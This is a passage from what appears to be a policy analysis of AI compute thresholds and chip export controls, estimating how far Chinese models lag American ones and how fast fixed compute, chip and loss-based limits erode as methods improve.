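|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gap (G) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Algorithmic progress per year (a) | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Growth in leader's compute per year (s) | 4.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Delay in learning methods (d) | 0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| **Erosion time** | 1.4 months | 4.3 months | 13.7 months |
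| **Follower's lag** | 1.0 month | 4.6 months | 13.8 months |
| Part of the lag due to chips | 1.0 month | 2.7 months | 9.6 months |

The low and high cases assume all four inputs are at their extremes at once, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, a reasonable range for the lag is about 2 to 7 months, and chips account for 1 to 5 of those months.

The low case also depends heavily on the follower learning methods with no delay. When methods improve 50-fold a year, even a three-month delay would raise the lag in that case from 1.0 month to 3.2 months.

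### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. It is also an original calculation.

| Input | Values tried | Erosion time (months) | Follower's lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in learning methods | 0 to 6 months | 4.3 | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| Compute gap | 1.6 to 3.5 | 2.4 to 6.5 | 3.4 to 5.9 |
| Growth in leader's compute | 4.3 to 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 to 6.1 |
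| Algorithmic progress | 50 to 3 | 2.6 to 9.1 | 4.1 to 5.3 |

Researchers argue most about the rate of algorithmic progress, a, but it matters least for the lag, because a faster rate closes the hardware gap sooner while increasing the setback from learning of advances late. The rate matters most for the erosion time, so a good estimate of it is much more useful for setting a fixed threshold than for judging how far behind a rival will be.

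This ranking holds only when the chips are one generation apart. A developer that has to pretrain a large modern model on Chinese chips faces a gap of perhaps 12 times relative to Blackwell, and the choice of chip then matters more than any other input.

### Two generations, and a chip that never improves

Once leaders move to Rubin, a buyer of H200s is two generations behind. Rubin's lead is much larger in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so the table gives both.

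| Restricted developer's position | Compute gap | Erosion time | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 against B200 | 2.3 | 4 months | 5 months |
| H200 against Rubin, 16-bit | 4.1 | 7 months | 6 months |
| H200 against Rubin, 8-bit | 8.9 | 11 months | 9 months |
| Chinese chips against B200 | 12 | 13 months | 10 months |

If each new generation multiplies speed by 2.3 and arrives every two years, a buyer whose chip type never improves falls another 2.7 months behind with each one. Its lag grows from 4.6 months to 7.3 after two years and 10 after four. If *a* is 3, each generation adds 4 months to the lag instead. This assumes that the buyer adds chips as quickly as the leader. If it can't, the lag grows faster.

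The delay from a frozen chip limit therefore grows quite slowly. With the middle values, four years without hardware improvement would leave the buyer less than a year behind, as long as it could keep learning the leader's methods.

### The measured gap

Several groups, including Epoch AI, have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did so in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compares several measures for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

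| Measure | Chinese model | Lag in months | How the lag is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, 2023 to 2025 | Best at the time | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Time since American models had the same score |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Age of the American model with similar ability, on public and private tests |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | The same, on tests DeepSeek chose |
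| British AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | Age of closed models with similar hacking skills |
| Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 | Time since an American model first scored higher |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Time since the nearest American scores |
| scaling01's forecast | Future Chinese models | 11 | Time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview |

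The Kimi K3 figure in the fifth row is based on Epoch AI's scores. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and the first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. Given Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K3's score alone, the lag could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months. Two other Chinese developers released their best models in August. On the same measure, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 4.9 months behind and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6.2 months behind.

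### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91% on a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. On a software test that CAISI had never published, the scores were 44% and 60%, and on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, 46% and 63%. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and can leave weak results out of its own report. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Epoch AI's index also gives nearly the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8.5 months.

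Moonshot chose to publish 35 test results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none covered hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. In Epoch AI's tests of research-level mathematics, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Hacking tests by the British and American governments also found a large gap. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks on exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of them. The assessment does not include an estimate of the lag in months.

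Changing the tests can also reverse an apparent trend. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October 2026, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the revised index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth on the old version. This most recent comparison suggests that the summer's figures made Chinese models look closer to American ones than they were. Converting the gap into months would require scores for older American models on the new tests.

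Percentage gaps are even harder to convert into months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% in October. On a test with a maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks as both countries' models approach the maximum, even if the lag in months stays the same.

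The lag also depends on whether unreleased models count. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. All the figures above use release dates, so they understate the lag if American companies hold finished models back longer than Chinese companies do. scaling01 thinks this happened in the summer of 2026, when uncertain rules made American companies cautious about releasing their strongest models.

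scaling01 got the 11-month forecast by extending the Chinese trend forward until it reached Mythos Preview's estimated score, which it does in March 2027. The other rows instead measure how long ago American models were as good as today's best Chinese model. The forward gap is longer than the backward gap whenever the follower improves more slowly than the leader recently has.

The same index can give two estimates of the lag. Epoch AI finds that the best openly published models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by four months on average in 2026, and by 8 points. At the American frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Progress comes in jumps, so measuring the time from one release to another can give a much shorter lag than dividing the score gap by an average rate.

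### Fewer months, more points

The lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it was about 3 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index, but American models had reached its level 14 months earlier. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind the best released American model, but its lag was only 4.4 months. Epoch AI's margins of error are about as large as these gaps, so the increase from 3 points to 5 is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that the gap in points fell by two-thirds, as the lag did.

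Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards, so a 5-point gap that once meant a delay of ten months now means about four. The lag formula predicts the same thing. The shrinking gap in the Asia Society's figures under the export controls may therefore reflect the leader's faster progress as much as any improvement by the follower.

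### How much of the gap is due to chips

The 4.6-month estimate is close to the measured lags of 4 to 8 months, but this agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it looks. The formula describes two developers that differ only in their chips and in how soon they learn new methods, while real Chinese developers also have less total compute.

Epoch AI's estimates show how much less. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the figure for GPT-5. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. With a compute gap of 16, the middle values predict a lag of 9 months even if Moonshot learned every method at once. The actual lag on Epoch AI's index was 6.7 months, as if Moonshot got about twice as much out of each operation as OpenAI did. (With a at 50, the formula would predict 6.2 months and there would be nothing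 to explain.)

A one-generation difference in chips would account for a factor of 2.3 in that sixteenfold gap. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, that factor would explain 30% of the lag, or about 2 of the 6.7 months. The rest would come from having fewer chips, using more of them for other work, or choosing a smaller training run. This rough estimate of 2 months, from one pair of models, is reasonably close to the 2.7 months in the middle case.

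Measuring the effect of chip limits properly would require a Chinese developer with the same money and staff but free access to chips, and none exists. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it also has no earlier period to use as a baseline.

Developers that can buy any chip are an imperfect comparison group for Chinese developers. On the same index, xAI's Grok 4.6 was 6.2 months behind when it came out in August 2026, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 5.9 months behind. Mistral Medium 3.5, a French model, was more than 16 months behind in April. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did better than all three. The comparison slightly favors Chinese developers, because it compares the best of several Chinese companies with single companies elsewhere. Still, a lag of four to six months is evidently normal for a developer that isn't in the lead, and doesn't by itself show that chip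 limits are working.

Several things make the true effect of worse hardware larger than the measured lag suggests, because they help Chinese developers get around the limits:

- Stockpiled and smuggled chips, which mean that some developers aren't a generation behind at all.
- Rented chips. The Decoder quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, saying that Chinese companies can easily rent them abroad, which undoes part of the restrictions.
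- Distillation. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation that Moonshot copied American models. That would make sense, since the public versions of those models have safeguards against such requests and a copier would collect few useful answers.

Other factors would hold Chinese developers back even with the best chips, which makes the true effect smaller. Chinese developers have less money to spend, although that is partly because they have no chips to buy. Beijing has restricted imports that Washington allowed. American companies also keep their methods and expensive data to themselves.

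Differences in talent could shorten or lengthen the delay. Patel credits Moonshot's small, very strong team with making up for much of its shortage of compute, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says Moonshot competes with "far, far fewer resources". If Chinese teams are unusually good, the delay understates the damage from worse chips. scaling01 assumes instead that American companies have more talent as well as more compute.

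tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. They want to know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down, and the answer depends on that division. Chip limits act mainly on the homegrown part, plus smuggling, while copying yields little once the leader stops.

Two recent changes come closer to an experiment. On November 19, 2026, a US rule began requiring licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. With a year between releases, its newest model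 would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before.

American companies have also become better at blocking distillation. A source told the same outlet that this was part of the reason Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and that the computing rule could delay the model into 2027. If the gap grows next year, it will be hard to tell whether the computing rule or the better blocking caused it.

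### What the date of first arrival misses

All these lags measure the time until one developer first releases one good model. They don't measure the disadvantages that Heim and Epoch AI both point to: running fewer experiments and serving fewer users.

These disadvantages grow much faster than the lag. Doubling the compute gap adds only about 2.3 months to the lag at the middle values, but it halves the number of experiments of a given size that a developer can run. With a 12-fold gap, a developer is 10 months behind and can run a twelfth as many experiments.

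The loss is smaller for serving users, where memory speed is often the limit. A B200 reads its memory 1.7 times as fast as an H200, so when memory speed is the limit, a developer with the same number of H200s could generate about 60% as much text. In The Decoder's report on Kimi K3, one commentator says a small lab "with taste" can train a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one".

The number of copies of a model running at once matters more now that companies use models as agents. scaling01 points out that in a serious contest between the two countries, a million Blackwell chips would run more copies, and run them faster, than a million Hoppers. Two countries with equally good models could still do very different amounts of work with them.

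Some of that work is AI research, so the shortage can also lengthen the lag. Suppose that running fewer experiments and agents cuts a follower's algorithmic progress from 10-fold a year to 7-fold, and that it can't copy the advances it misses. Its lag then grows by more than a month every year, on top of whatever it loses from older chips. This is more plausible now than when the US government wrote the first chip limits, because METR has found that AI assistance probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

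## What this means for setting thresholds

A limit on compute can serve two purposes, and they call for opposite adjustments. If a government wants to keep its own developers ahead, it needs a limit defined relative to the frontier. It can raise that limit whenever leading developers get better hardware, because the lead depends only on the ratio between their compute and that of the developers it restricts. If it instead wants to keep a dangerous capability scarce, it needs a limit that falls as methods improve.

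In the lag formula, the largest training runs grow by a factor of s each year, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of a. The ratio between the two limits therefore grows by a factor of s × a each year. If leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, the ratio grows 12-fold a year when a is 3 and 40-fold when a is 10. A single number can therefore serve both purposes in the year officials choose it, but it soon stops doing so.

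Safety rules such as the EU's serve both purposes to some extent. Regulators looking for dangers that nobody has seen yet can concentrate on the largest training runs, where new abilities usually appear first. Once they have found a danger, they also have to watch for it in smaller runs.

### Following one capability down

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a government wants its threshold to keep covering every model that could have that capability. After t years, the threshold has to be

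10^26 / a^t

To keep covering the same capabilities, a threshold set at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall by about 9% a month if algorithmic progress cuts the compute they require by a factor of 3 each year, and by about 17% a month if the factor is 10. After two years, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the first case and 10^24 FLOP in the second. The second figure is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3.

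The next table shows when the threshold would reach training runs that small clusters can complete in 100 days at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

| Cluster | Training compute in 100 days | Time until the threshold falls this far, a = 3 | The same, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 H100s | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 H100s (one server) | 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 7.5 years | 3.6 years |
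| 1 H100 | 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 9.4 years | 4.5 years |

At the H100's launch price, the eight chips in one server cost about $350,000, which many companies and universities can afford. Faster chips bring the dates forward. If a new generation arrives every two years and is 2.3 times as fast as the last, a server with eight of the newest chips would be enough after 5.4 years when a is 3, and after 3 years when a is 10.

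Scale-dependent improvements make the dates later, because small runs benefit less from them. The bottom rows assume that methods keep improving at the same rate for runs thousands of times smaller than the one that first showed the capability. Nobody has measured whether they do, so those rows are much less reliable than the top one.

A falling threshold also covers more and more harmless models. It depends only on the number of operations, so a company that trains a model on 10^24 FLOP with outdated methods has the same duties as one that uses the best methods.

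### The pressure to raise thresholds

Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds, because the number of models above any fixed threshold is growing quickly, with more added each year than the year before. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

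The forecast starts from the world's total AI compute, which the authors expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. The largest single run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. This share strongly affects the result, because a run that uses half of the total doesn't leave much for other large models.

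Kumar and Manning warn that these counts aren't the number of models a regulator would have to handle. Some of the models will be available only in other countries, such as China. But companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties, and the forecast doesn't count them.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far keeps the number of covered models from growing. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This makes the rule easy to administer and suits a regulator looking for new dangers. But it doesn't help limit how many models pose a known danger, because the threshold rises about fourfold a year while the compute needed for that danger falls.

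The same forecast gives a rough estimate of how many more models a falling threshold would cover. Kumar and Manning found that total compute rises about tenfold from one tenfold band of model size to the next, which implies that each band contains a similar number of models. Each tenfold cut in a threshold would then add about 15 models a year. Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and grows fourfold a year, while the threshold starts at 10^26 and falls tenfold a year (a = 10). After two years the rule would cover about 60 new models a year, four times as many as the relative threshold. The true number would be higher, because the underlying database includes only notable models and misses many small ones.

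### Fixed limits with scheduled reviews

The simplest design puts a number in the law and sets dates for reconsidering it. Developers can tell before training whether they will cross the threshold and plan for the costs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* favours this kind of design.

The EU AI Act allows updates to its compute threshold but contains no formula for them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. This would leave regulators with many fewer models to oversee. It would also exempt models as capable as those the original threshold was meant to catch, because developers now get far more capability from 10^25 FLOP than they did when the EU chose that number.

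The main objection to reviews is that they come too rarely. If officials will accept a threshold that is up to R times too high, then

longest interval between reviews, in years = ln(R) / ln(a)

For a threefold error, the interval is 12 months if a is 3, but less than 6 months if a is 10. With yearly reviews and an a of 10, the threshold is ten times too high by the end of each year. Officials can allow for this by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute that the capability needs on the day of the review. By the rough count above, this adds about 15 models a year, which seems reasonable.

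Hooker's alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically. A legislature could write the rate of adjustment into the law, but researchers disagree about that number most. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, two years of automatic cuts would lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 at an a of 3, to 10^24 at 10, and to 4 × 10^22 at 50. A safer rule would require an agency to find the least compute that any known model has used to reach the capability and set the threshold some distance below that. Without that margin, the threshold would always follow a model that had already been released.

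### Chip limits that move

Export controls can use the same idea in reverse. If the limit always trails the newest chip by one generation, the restricted developer's lag due to chips stays at about 2.7 months, using the middle values. If the limit is frozen, each new generation adds roughly another 2.7 months. A trailing limit suits a government that wants a lead of known size and wants to keep selling its older chips. It needs updating only about every two years, when a new generation arrives.

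The January 2026 limit trails the B200 by one generation, but officials set it as a TPP of 21,000 rather than as a number of generations. To stay one generation behind Rubin, they would have to let China buy the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000. They could also decide that a two-generation lag is better. That choice is easier to make if the lag is measured in months rather than in TPP.

The SCALE Act, a bill from Republican congressman John Moolenaar, would instead set the limit relative to Chinese chips. It would reportedly allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best ones China can make at scale. The Ascend 910C's TPP is about 80% of the H200's, or roughly 12,600. If the bill measured performance by TPP and used the 910C as the benchmark, the limit would be about 13,900, which would exclude the H200.

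The table compares these options using an original calculation. It shows only the part of the lag due to chips, with a = 10, fourfold growth in leaders' compute, and equal numbers of chips on both sides.

| Best hardware available to the restricted developer | Compute gap against the B200 | Lag due to chips |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2.3 | 2.7 months |
| American chip at 110% of the Ascend 910C's TPP | 2.6 | 3.1 months |
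| American chip two generations behind | 5.3 | 5.4 months |
| Chinese chips, for a large modern model | 12 | 8.1 months |
| H20, for pretraining | 15 | 8.8 months |

Measured by the lag, the bill is less than two weeks stricter than the January 2026 rule. That would change as American chips improve, because the bill's limit would rise only when China's chips improve. Huawei doesn't plan to beat the H200 until late 2027.

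The argument for the bill is that a buyer who can already get a similar chip at home gains little from an American one. The bottom two rows give this some support. They show that a limit as low as the H20 does almost nothing more to slow pretraining, because a developer can switch to Chinese chips and lose about the same amount of time. Selling chips near the Chinese level would also take some customers away from Huawei, which answers part of Jensen Huang's complaint.

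But TPP makes Chinese chips look better than they have proved in training. According to the table, an American chip with only 10% more TPP could shorten a developer's lag from 8.1 months to 3.1, because its software, links and memory work much better. That estimate uses a 12-fold gap, which comes partly from Meituan's low reported throughput and may be too pessimistic. DeepSeek's test of the 910C gives a 3.8-fold gap, which reduces the saving to about one month.

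The bill's limit also wouldn't restrict the number of chips. Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, and a million American chips at 13,900 TPP would have the same total rated speed as 386,000 B200s.

### Caps on total compute

Moolenaar's earlier proposal would have limited quantity by capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's. Such a cap restricts what a lag in months doesn't measure, including how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many users and agents they can serve. The country also can't get around it by buying more of a weaker chip.

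The objection is that estimates of China's total capacity differ. Heim estimates a roughly tenfold American lead, which would put China at the cap already and allow no more imports. The chart in the same commentary puts China at 16% of American capacity, and CSIS's count of chips puts it at 32%, before adjusting for quality. A rule based on any of these figures would start with an argument about smuggled chips, old chips and Huawei's output. Washington also can't control how many chips China makes, so it could enforce the cap only by reducing exports as Chinese production grew.

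A cap on a country's total compute doesn't prevent it from training one very good model. If the capped country pools its compute in one project while its rival's is spread over several companies, a tenfold gap in national compute may be only a two- or threefold gap between the leading projects.

### The rule on rented chips

Any limit on chip sales loses much of its effect if the buyer can rent better chips abroad. A developer renting Blackwells has no generation lag, so the 2.7 months in the table become zero. In November 2026, the US government moved to close this gap.

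The aim, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, is to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main requirements, which took effect on November 19:

- A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
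- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. TechSpot says the rule was aimed at businesses like Megaspeed, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

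This approach has an advantage over a chip threshold because it controls who uses the compute, wherever the chip is, so it doesn't need a new number each time Nvidia releases a product. It works for either purpose, provided that another rule sets the limit on compute.

Its weakness is that operators have to know who their customers are. Ansari considers identity checks straightforward for a single provider, but notes that a customer turned away by one can split its work among several, and billing records don't extend across companies. Software can also look for training runs. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the data centres were cooperative. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

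### Testing the model instead

A government could regulate capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy for it. For example, a rule that applies to any model able to find serious software flaws doesn't erode when training takes less compute. The American framework of January 2025, since withdrawn, partly did this by exempting models weaker than the best open one.

A developer knows a model's training compute in advance but can test its abilities only once there is a model to test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that tests may also miss new capabilities. Public tests are a poor basis for a legal trigger because developers can tune their models to them, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest. A developer that wanted to stay below a capability limit would instead have an incentive to make its model look less capable.

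Pretraining loss is a possible compromise because it is continuous and developers can measure it early. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed basing limits on it. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a better way of checking a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test.

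There may be little time to agree on thresholds. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76, the level at which a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics, to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit doesn't weaken when developers find better pretraining methods, because those methods lower the loss and bring a developer to the limit sooner. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better guide than compute for this reason. But the newsletter itself argues that loss misses "at least half the picture" because it leaves out everything after pretraining.

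Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on December 4, called loss "an excellent research tool" and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. One, as Lorica reports, is that developers would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although it has alignment problems of its own. Another is that developers could find better training methods while waiting for the limit to rise, then apply them all at once, causing a jump in progress.

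Ivanov estimated that, among 19 open reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts we can assume it does.

At a fixed loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 6.9 points a year. A tenfold increase in compute adds perhaps 10 to 15 points, so that gain is equivalent to an a of about 3 to 5. This suggests that a loss limit would erode about as fast as a compute limit if a is at the low end of its range, and much more slowly if a is really 10.

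A limit on loss could also erode faster than Ivanov's data suggest. OpenAI's o3, released only a year after GPT-4o, scored 22 points higher at about the same loss. That gain is three times Ivanov's yearly rate, and it came from a new way to train models after pretraining. Under a limit on loss, every developer would be looking for more methods like it.

Comparing companies is a smaller problem. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This spreads the prediction error for a passage over more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. If one company uses 30% more tokens than another for the same text, a loss per token of 0.58 at the first is equivalent to 0.76 at the second. A common limit on loss per token would therefore restrict Anthropic sooner. Several OpenAI employees replied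 that they could easily correct for this, and Ivanov did so by measuring loss in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z, but it could be extremely capable. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies could easily raise a model's loss while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that they could but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Loss may be good enough for a voluntary agreement among a few companies that inspect one another, but it would work poorly for a law that companies want to evade.

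Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that companies use, or make them wait before deploying new models. He wants to slow AI research itself, because limits on finished models let companies keep accumulating better methods. If a rival stole those methods, the companies would probably abandon the limits. But better methods also erode caps on compute, so the choice depends partly on whether secret progress or cheaper training is the greater worry.

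### When small clusters are enough

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks when control through compute stops being possible. A ban on large training runs works only while advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model trainable below the limit is harmless. Better methods eventually break both conditions. At Barnett's end point, a single consumer graphics card is enough to train an advanced model, and governments would have to monitor almost every powerful computer.

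Control could fail long before training takes that little compute, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Once one dangerous model exists, controlling large clusters is no longer enough. Barnett therefore prioritises preventing the training run, and advises governments to act early because they may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

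Governments could delay that point by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train a large model across many small sites. They could also lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of distributed training. Each step is more intrusive than the last. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. That is tolerable only while a rule covers a handful of large companies rather than thousands of servers.

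Restricting algorithmic research would address the cause of the erosion. Barnett suggests that this might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. This reasoning depends on people doing the research, a condition that seems to be weakening, since METR estimates that AI assistance already accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

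Compute thresholds can be useful even if they are temporary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that careful development at the frontier gives society time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. On this view, a threshold that works for two or three years is worthwhile if people use that time to prepare. But where there is no good defence, as Pilz and colleagues believe is the case for some biological weapons, the threshold only delays the danger.

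Barnett also notes that some dangerous capabilities may take a lot of compute to use. If a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons for a very long time, or when many copies work together, large clusters remain a useful place to intervene. Export controls meant to keep a lead can also remain useful past Barnett's end point, because a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies of the same model, even if anyone can train it.

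### How long rules take to change

Rules usually take about a year to catch up with a known problem. The table shows three cases and how much the compute needed for a given capability fell during each delay.

| Change | Time taken | Fall if a = 3 | Fall if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US chip rule (October 2022) until the rule covering chips with slowed links took effect (November 2023) | 13 months | 3.3-fold | 12-fold |
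| EU adoption of the 10^25 threshold (June 2024) until its duties applied (August 2025) | 14 months | 3.6-fold | 15-fold |
| McGuire's description of the rental gap (December 2025) until the US rule on it (November 2026) | 11 months | 2.7-fold | 8-fold |

All three took longer than a one-generation hardware gap takes to erode, which is 4.3 months with the middle values and 9.1 months if a is 3. If a is 10, a tenfold gap erodes in 12 months, about as long as a rule takes. So unless progress is at the slow end of the estimates, a government that has to write a new rule for every adjustment can't keep a falling threshold accurate to within a factor of three. It might manage a factor of 10 to 15, and should set the initial threshold lower by that factor.

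Keeping a lead is less demanding because new chip generations arrive about every two years, so a rule that takes a year to draft can keep pace with them. Yet the main American TPP threshold stayed at 4,800 for more than three years, which suggests that drafting time wasn't the obstacle to updating it.

With the November 2026 rule, too, the slow part was getting officials to agree. The government issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and lets companies comment for 60 days afterwards. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department and others had pressed for action for months while the Commerce Department stood in the way. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the rule themselves, as Commerce acknowledged in its own press release. McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted until the White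 House overruled it.
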